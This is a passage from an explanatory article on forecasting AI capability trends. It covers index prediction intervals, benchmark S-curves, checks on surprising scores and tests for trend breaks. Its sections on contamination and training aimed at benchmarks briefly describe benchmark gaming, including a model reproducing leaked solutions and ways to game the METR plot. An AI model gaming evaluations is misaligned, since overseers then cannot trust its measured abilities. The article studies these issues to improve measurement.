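The formula for σ assumes that the records are independent, that they are normally distributed around a straight line, and that the new result comes from the same process. Nine records are too few to check these assumptions, and the t multiplier allows for a poorly estimated scatter only if they hold.

The scatter is also measured only from models that set records, so the interval doesn't cover the many models from leading developers that do not. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, scored 149.97, more than three and a half points below the nine-record line. It is excluded from the scatter because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 153.06 six days earlier. The interval can even include scores too low to be a new record. For GPT-5.3 Codex, it began at 153.0, when the record already stood at 155.1.

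Selection also affects forecasts of how good the best model will be on a particular day. The line passes through records on their release dates, but given the gaps between the 13 records, the current record is on average already 32 days old. At 14.2 points a year, this puts the best available model about 1.3 points below the line. A forecaster who reads the value for 31 December straight off the line will tend to be too high by about that much.

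Errors in the scores are probably not independent either. OpenAI models set ten of the 13 records, and some of them are closely related, such as o3 and o3-pro. More importantly, Epoch AI estimates all the values together, from overlapping sets of benchmarks. If the errors were independent, its published intervals imply that measurement error alone would scatter the 13 records by about 1.4 points. The actual scatter is 1.2 points, and that includes real differences between models. This suggests that the errors are partly shared. A shared error can tilt the whole line without adding to the scatter, so the formula does not account for it.

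Epoch AI's own prediction interval accounts for this. The researchers resampled the data behind the index 500 times, recalculated the records' values and refitted the line each time, then added the scatter around each line. Interpolating between the dates in the table gives a 90% interval of about 164.4 to 173.9 for 9 November. The simple formula gives 165.4 to 170.4 for the same line and level, about half as wide. A rounded score of 174 is right at the upper edge of the wider interval. Bogaart and colleagues are correct that Fable 5.2 was above the trend, but the evidence that it was a surprise is much weaker than a z of 4.3 suggests.

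Even resampling cannot account for a change in the trend's slope. The September table has five records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and a line fitted to them rises by 2.3 points a year. For o1-mini, three months later, the line predicts 129.2, with a 95% interval of 124.3 to 134.1, but the actual value was 136.6. For GPT-5 it predicts 131.3, which is nearly 19 points too low, and the upper limit of the interval is only 138.5.

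A published extrapolation from late 2025 avoids the hindsight in these examples. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Using the two models that anchor the ECI to convert between scales gives 13.1 points a year, the same as the nine-record line. Extending that rate from GPT-5 gives 166.5 for 9 November 2026, and even the top of their range gives only 170. They also extended the trend to October 2028, but warned that such a naive forecast ignores whatever drives the trend. By November 2026, a little over a year into that three-year forecast, the index had made roughly half of the predicted rise.

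### From a general index to a particular benchmark

Few people want a forecast of general ability for its own sake. To predict a benchmark score, a forecaster can put the predicted ability into that benchmark's S-curve. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 166 and a slope of 0.21, the nine-record line's prediction for November 2026 becomes a score of 51%, and its 95% interval of 161.9 to 170.5 becomes 30% to 72%. The interval is under nine points wide on the index but 42 percentage points wide on the benchmark, before allowing for the benchmark's own noise.

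Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested this two-step approach against simpler ones in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six methods, three starting from training compute and three from release date. In each group, one method predicted the benchmark score directly, while the other two first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it to a score. That measure was either the main component of a model's scores on several benchmarks, as in the work of Ruan and colleagues, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

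The backtest used 38 models and the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and tested it on the fourth. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error) for the best models of their time, in percentage points.

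| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the main component of other scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Dates gave better predictions than compute in both two-step methods. For models in general, compute did better. A curve predicting score from compute missed by 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for one using date. This is probably because weak and strong models come out every month, so the date is little help in predicting an ordinary model's score. The best models tend to use the most compute and the newest methods available, so their dates reflect both. Each test group had so few leading models that the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

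Pimpale and colleagues then used dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to complete tasks in many steps. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of cybersecurity exercises, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. The researchers preferred Elo to the slightly more accurate alternative because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating.

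An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with the researchers' own simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for simple and highly optimised setups.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, optimised setup | Forecast date of a high score (95% interval) |
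|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench assume an optimised setup. All three intervals extend further after the predicted date than before it, because a slightly shallower slope delays reaching a given score by much more than a slightly steeper one brings it forward.

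On SWE-Bench Verified, the best scores at the start of 2026 were a little over 80%. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 the previous November. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, a smaller error than the method's typical miss in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because they fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before reasoning training became common. But they also assumed that a perfect agent would score 100%, which would be too high if some of the test's problems are faulty. Developers' published scores can't be used to test the 54% forecast, which applies only to the researchers' simple scaffold.

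One reasonably good result doesn't show how far ahead the method works. Some test periods in the backtest were only two months long, while the forecasts for January 2026 extended almost a year ahead and the one for RE-Bench nearly two years.

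## Checking whether a surprising score is real

A residual is only meaningful if the new score came from the same kind of test as the scores used to set the baseline. If a developer allowed the model more attempts, or the questions had leaked into its training data, part of the residual comes from those differences. A forecaster who finds such a difference should estimate how much it raised the score and recompute the residual, because the corrected score may still be surprisingly high.

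### Two scores for o3

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model had solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the publicly released version, which solved about 10%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two scores. OpenAI's score came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290, so the standard errors are about 3.2 and 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, and the actual difference was about four times as large.

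Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computation per problem. The two scores also came from different sets of problems, and the released model was not the version that OpenAI had announced. We can't tell from the two scores how much each of these mattered, because they all changed at once.

The earlier models' scores of 2% or less came from Epoch AI's own tests, so Epoch AI's score of 10% is the fairer comparison. Using it reduces the jump from about 23 percentage points to 8, or from 2.8 to 1.7 units of log-odds. That is still a large rise for a few months, and it would have surprised a forecaster who expected no change.

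### Scaffolds, attempts and missing problems

A better scaffold can add as much to a score as a new model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-Bench Verified, mentioned earlier, nearly doubled with the best public scaffold. CodeSOTA's *Is SWE-bench Verified Contaminated?* reports a smaller gap for one model, which scored 81% with an agent scaffold and 69% without one, but it gives few details of the comparison.

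The best check is to run the previous record holder in the new scaffold. Suppose the old model scored 60% in its original scaffold and scores 68% in the new one, where the new model scores 75%. The scaffold then accounts for 8 of the 15 points gained, and the new model for 7.

Extra attempts have a similar effect. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

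1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten. The gain is smaller if the model has to choose which answer to submit without knowing which is right. A forecaster should therefore check how many attempts the model had and how the developer chose among them. The effect can extend to many problems in a benchmark. When OpenAI ran o3 on SWE-bench Verified 64 times, the model did not succeed consistently on at least 138 of the 500 problems.

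Selective reporting can leave out bad runs or some of the problems. If scores typically vary by 2 points from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the average. OpenAI disclosed that its 74.9% score for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified left out 23 of the 500 problems because it could not validate them on its own systems. On all 500, the score could have been anywhere from 71% to 76%. Such an omission in an old record also distorts later residuals. If GPT-5's score on all 500 problems was 71%, the gain to the next records was larger than it looked.

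### Computation per task

Reasoning models usually score higher when they can work for longer, so a developer can raise a score by spending more on each answer. If a new model beats the old one only at a higher cost per task, that is a sign that extra spending raised the score. A forecaster should compare the two models at the same cost per task, or compare their full curves of score against cost if the developer publishes them.

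People disagree about how much of recent progress came from spending ever more to run models on each task. If most of it did, the trend should slow once the spending becomes unaffordable. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this spending is not the main explanation. A commenter on the piece proposed checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than their time horizon.

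Suppose the time horizon rises from one hour to eight, and the cost of running a model on a task of that length rises from $5 to $40. The model still costs $5 per hour of human work it replaces. If the cost rises to $400 instead, the model costs $50 per hour of human work, and the trend is much less sustainable. A follow-up by Redwood Research looked at the cost of running models on METR's tasks and concluded that the improvements had not come from AI getting less affordable.

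That is evidence against unsustainable spending, but extra computation may still have mattered, because a new model can use far more computation than its predecessor and still cost much less than a person. To work out how much of a residual came from extra computation, a forecaster still needs to know what the new model would have scored on its predecessor's computation budget.

### Faulty tests and new versions

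Wrong answer keys usually hold scores down, and correcting them makes scores jump. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs from open-source Python projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes tests that the model can't see. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description didn't mention that name.

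The share of faulty problems is lower in the whole benchmark than in the audited set, because the audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, which is more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for further progress.

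A score above such a ceiling needs explaining. On the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. AI agents supervised by humans flagged 200 broken problems, and engineers flagged 249 in a separate review.

Some of these faults make a problem easier because the tests let incomplete solutions pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all problems according to the agent review, and 9.4% according to the engineers. A model that passed all of these easier problems and every sound problem would score only 75–77%. A model that scored 80.3% must also have passed at least 26 problems with other faults. It may have guessed requirements missing from the description, or the reviewers may have been too strict, but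 it may also have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after this audit.

A new version of a test can produce a jump in scores without a better model, as it did on FrontierMath. Changes in how researchers calculate results can also change scores. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the statistical model behind its time horizons. The correction lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and had less effect on older models, which made the trend slightly less steep. A forecaster can catch such changes by reading the changelog and comparing an old model's scores before and after the change.

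### Questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. One sign is an answer containing details that the model could not have worked out from the question. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems on SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

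Those 31 problems were worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. They probably inflated GPT-5.2's score by at most that much, since the model may have solved some without remembering the answer.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for 15 turns each, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much they revealed. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini gave the exact code change from a problem's identifier alone. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so a second judge checked that it had not revealed too much in its questions.

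The recalled solutions are strong evidence of contamination, and OpenAI's own model was among those that recalled them. This evidence holds even though OpenAI had a competitive reason to discredit the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had held the record on it for most of its history. The experiment did not measure how many points contamination added to any model's score.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure inflation statistically for AIME 2025, that year's edition of the mathematics competition. Models released before the competition in February 2025 cannot have seen its questions, while later models might have. The researchers compared scores on AIME 2025 with scores on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems that was public before any of the models came out. If both scores follow S-curves in training compute, their log-odds should form a straight line when plotted against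 each other. They therefore fitted

log-odds of AIME score = α + β × (log-odds of MATH-500 score) + γ × late

Here "late" is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for the others. γ measures how much better the later models did on AIME 2025 than earlier models with the same MATH-500 score. If γ were 0.4, a later model expected to score 50% would score about 60%.

With 90 models, the estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). If there were no real shift, a difference at least this large would arise about 15% of the time. The estimate was only about 1.4 times its standard error, so the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimate. There was no clear evidence of inflation, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest amount.

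The method also can't separate contamination from other changes after February 2025. If developers began to train more heavily on competition mathematics, γ would be positive even if no questions had leaked. Developers may also have finished collecting training data for some of the later models before the competition, which would hide part of any contamination effect.

### Training aimed at the benchmark

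A developer can also raise a score by training on problems that closely resemble the test. The usual sign is a large gain on one benchmark and little improvement on others that need the same skills. The "Benchmaxx" variant of Llama mentioned earlier looks like an extreme example. New questions written by someone outside the company are a good check, because a narrowly trained model should do worse on them.

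Small tests are especially vulnerable to gaming. The original task collection in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) combined two existing sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important part of the time-horizon range depended on only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and the post argues that training on cybersecurity contests could raise a model's measured horizon. This shows that a developer could game the measure, but it isn't evidence that any developer has done so.

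### Passing the tests and being useful

A score can be free of all these faults and still overstate how useful a model is. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

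The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR allowed for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests. On average, the approval rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to failure to fix the bug. METR does not treat the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers can usually revise their work.

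If the gap stayed at 24 points, it would not affect residuals, because it would lower the predicted and actual scores equally. A widening gap would matter, because part of each benchmark gain would not carry over to real projects. METR found that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the standard error was 5.5. Among record-setting models alone, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, the gap narrowed. The evidence for slower progress is therefore weak, although there is strong evidence for a gap in level.

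### Time horizons inside companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate both the level and the pace of progress. It compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real internal work reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

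Those ratios compare the companies' results with estimates for matching models. Naam also compares those results with the best model available on 1 September, which had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam extrapolates the benchmark side of the comparison by converting ECI values into time horizons. Epoch AI originally found that the time horizon doubles with every five index points. At that rate, a ratio of 33 equals about 25 points. A five-point error in the conversion would change the ratio by a factor of two, so it could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

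A bigger problem is that the two sides measure different kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear criteria for success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer with little knowledge of the project. If the companies' figures are based on how long their own experienced staff take, they give a much shorter time for the same task. A tenfold difference, like the one METR found between its own engineers and contractors, would reduce the ratio from 33 to about 3.

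Human baselines can also bias the comparison against models. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let people use AI on some of its research tasks, which shortens the human times and therefore the models' measured horizons.

Real work also varies more in ways unrelated to length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex inference coding tasks. They completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon must be around two hours, about ten times their 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The formula used earlier, with α = 1, gives a ratio of only four.

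A few impossible tasks could produce this pattern. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks are impossible for an agent whatever their length, perhaps because it lacks access to the necessary files. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With α = 1, the impossible tasks cut the 80% horizon to a quarter of its former length but reduce the 50% horizon by only 30%. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam's post lists impossible tasks among the objections it addresses.

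Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is weak evidence of how long an agent can work reliably inside a company. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents can also do better than their measured horizons suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, describes this happening on very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler.

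Time horizons could be much shorter in the workplace than on benchmarks and still grow at the same rate. If workplace horizons were always one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, both would double equally fast. With a doubling time of four months, workplace horizons would be about 20 months behind, since 33 is about five doublings. METR reports roughly this pattern across several domains, with similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons.

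Naam's claim about the growth rate is a better challenge to the trend. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. But four months is only about one doubling at the predicted pace, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to the share of impossible tasks. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

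METR's latest tests give some support to the idea that benchmark progress carries over only partly to other work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evidence on abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

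These results are also more about how capable models are than how fast they improve. A company could test Naam's claim about the rate of improvement by running every new model on a fixed set of real internal tasks for a year or more, then comparing how fast performance on those tasks improves with how fast the same models' benchmark horizons grow.

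## Deciding whether repeated surprises mean the trend has changed

A surprising score that passes these checks can mean several things. The model may be an unusually good one, and the next few may score near the old trend. The developer may have made a one-off advance, after which progress continues at its old pace from a higher level. Or the pace may have risen, in which case forecasts from the old baseline will get steadily worse.

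### Noise, a jump or a new slope

Suppose the old baseline is the line a + bt, where t is the date, and something may have changed on date τ. After that date the possibilities are:

- noise: y = a + bt
- a jump of size J: y = a + bt + J
- a slope that is steeper by c: y = a + bt + c(t − τ)

The residuals from the old trend line then average zero, stay near J, or keep growing. In an invented example, an index had been rising by 14 points a year, and a record set three months after τ is 3.5 points above the line. The table shows the residuals to expect from later records in each case.

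| | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jump of 3.5 points | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Slope doubles | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 | 14 |

The first surprise is the same in every row, so only later records can show which row is right. The forecaster should keep the old trend line fixed while waiting for them, because refitting it after each record pulls it towards the new results and makes a real change harder to see.

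A temporary speedup in progress can also look like a new slope until the old pace returns, after which it looks like a jump.

### Why a breakpoint always improves the fit

A line with a breakpoint always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is the special case with no change at the breakpoint. In practice it almost always fits better, because chance bends any set of points a little. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post about time horizons, proposed checking whether a two-piece line fits better than a single one. A commenter objected that it always will, since one could use the extra parameter just to hit the last point exactly. Searching for the best break date makes the model even more flexible.

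One remedy is to charge a price for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

S is the sum of the squared misses, n the number of results and k the number of fitted parameters. The preferred curve has the lowest BIC. With 13 results, one extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it reduces S by at least 18%, and two extra parameters only if they reduce S by at least 33%.

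A single line through the 13 reasoning-model records in Epoch AI's September table leaves S at 14.7. In the best fit with one bend, the slope rises from 12.7 to 17.4 points a year at the end of October 2025. This fit lowers S to about 10.5, a 29% reduction. The bend adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope, and the reduction is slightly too small to justify them.

If someone had named October 2025 in advance, the date would not have counted as a fitted parameter, and the same bend would easily have passed the test. A hypothesis about when a trend will change is therefore worth much more if someone publishes it before the results come in.

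### How soon a change would show

The time a change in trend takes to become visible is the margin of error divided by the increase in slope. Epoch AI's intervals for recent records extend about 3 points either side. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scores 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. If a slope of 14 points a year doubles, scores rise above the old trend by an extra 14 points a year, so the gap passes 3 points after about two and a half months, or later if the slope increases by less.

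| New pace as a multiple of the old | Time to a 3-point surplus |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8.6 months |
| 1.5 | 5.1 months |
| 2 | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 1.3 months |

These times assume that a new record appears as soon as one could reveal the change. Given the past gaps between records, the average wait for the next one is about a month, so a doubled slope would usually be detectable after three and a half months. Using Epoch AI's wider resampled interval, nearly 5 points either side, would add another month and a half. The forecaster would then know that something had changed, but would need about as long again to tell a doubled slope from a jump.

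### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A stricter test than BIC is to see how well each curve predicts results it has not seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, did this for four measures of progress:

- the ECI, with a value for GPT-3.5 that extends it back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index built from FrontierMath, MATH Level 5, mock AIME problems and results from the testing site MathArena;
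- an index built from the second version of WeirdML.

The researchers built the last two measures with the same item response theory as the ECI, but from results on individual questions. They fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new slope for reasoning models |
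| Piecewise line | At most one breakpoint, if BIC supports it | Possibly one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Ever faster acceleration |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite ability on a fixed date |

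The researchers refitted each curve after every new result, using the same expanding-window procedure as the earlier backtest of ECI records. For the ECI, their first fit used results up to June 2024. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors on results up to six months ahead. A spurious bend doesn't improve a curve's rank in this test, because extending the bend into the future makes the curve's predictions wrong.

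They also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only records, another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two turned the records into daily series so that a busy month would not count for more than a quiet one. They then removed one observation (or one block of days) at a time to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best.

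The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate trends for reasoning models and older models did best across the three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the results don't show whether the pace changed once or was still rising. The curves give similar forecasts six months ahead but very different ones three years ahead.

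WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted it best. On that benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

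The winning curve also relies on hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, before any had been released. The study is good evidence that the pace changed in 2024, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted the change.

The size of the change is also not very certain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown 90% faster since April 2024, five months before o1-mini, and that METR's time horizon had grown 40% faster since October 2024. But the September table's records before o1-mini have a slope of 2.3 points a year, which would make the later pace about six times as fast. This ratio depends as much on the old slope as on the new one, and there are few records from which to estimate the old slope.

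### The shorter doubling time of METR's horizon

METR originally estimated that the 50% time horizon doubled every seven months. It noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but only six models supported this. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, with estimates of roughly three months for 2025 models alone and four for 2024 and 2025 models together. At 3.5 months per doubling, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

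The speed-up does not seem to come from errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertain times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people did the harder tasks, a bias that could change the slope.

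The time-horizon scale is a more serious problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but above 30 minutes it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving series of models would move quickly from 2 minutes to 30 and then appear to slow down.

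This can't explain the fast growth of recent horizons, which are many hours long. It may mean that the old trend, which partly ran through the flat stretch, overstated how fast ability was improving then. If so, ability later sped up by more than the doubling times suggest.

The faster pace may still be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* points to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers used little computing power for it at first, so they could increase the amount very quickly, but this source of extra growth would end once the amount matched that used for pretraining. The post estimates that capabilities would arrive less than a year earlier than the longer-term trend implies.

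### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview prompted a similar argument in spring 2026. Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. It calculated that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace. METR's time horizon could not be used to determine whether this was a jump or an acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, at the upper end of what its tasks could measure.

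Two facts gave good reason to suspect a jump. Mythos belonged to a new and more expensive class of models, probably much larger than the Opus models, and a developer can't move to a larger class every few months. Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old line, so whatever raised Mythos's score had not done the same for Anthropic's other models.

Another suspicion was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic's answer that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance." Anthropic had interviewed the researchers involved but would not publish the details. The analysis names a larger training run as another likely cause.

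Later models made a one-time jump less plausible as the full explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the unreleased models are not. Adding more of the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

A jump and a new slope can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted the same data with a step at Mythos and a different slope after it. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. Allowing for the step removes part of the acceleration but leaves most of it. dprkay thought the pace had been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace.

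The data can't support much more precision than that. dprkay points out that the error bars are large enough that some of the pattern could be noise. The index may also tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the unreleased models public as unnamed points on a graph. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

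Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives several ranges from the report, which answer different questions.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI growth, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
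| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 assumes that the main analysis uses the right models, dates and curve. The next row shows the results when those choices change. Its lower end is close to no acceleration, so a reader who sees only the confidence interval will be too confident.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Low early scores would inflate the ratio if they made the old slope too shallow. Suppose Anthropic's measured pace had risen from 14 points a year to 27, a ratio of 1.9. If its true earlier pace was 19 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.4. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold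 Since October 2025* (2026) also lists overfitting to benchmarks among METR's reasons why its estimate might be too high.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, some respondents put the overall speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

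Outsiders can check very little of this attribution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of progress in training methods. The benchmark figures are evidence of some acceleration, but they don't show what caused it.

### A late speed-up at one company

In a reply to METR's assessment, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI doing research. The slope of the overall ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, but nostalgebraist reads this as a speedup at OpenAI alone. The overall trend followed OpenAI's models because they set most of the records afterwards. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace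 twice in a row.

On this reading, Anthropic in late 2025 was getting the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. Nobody credited AI research assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because they were not yet good enough, so a similar change at Anthropic doesn't obviously need a different cause.

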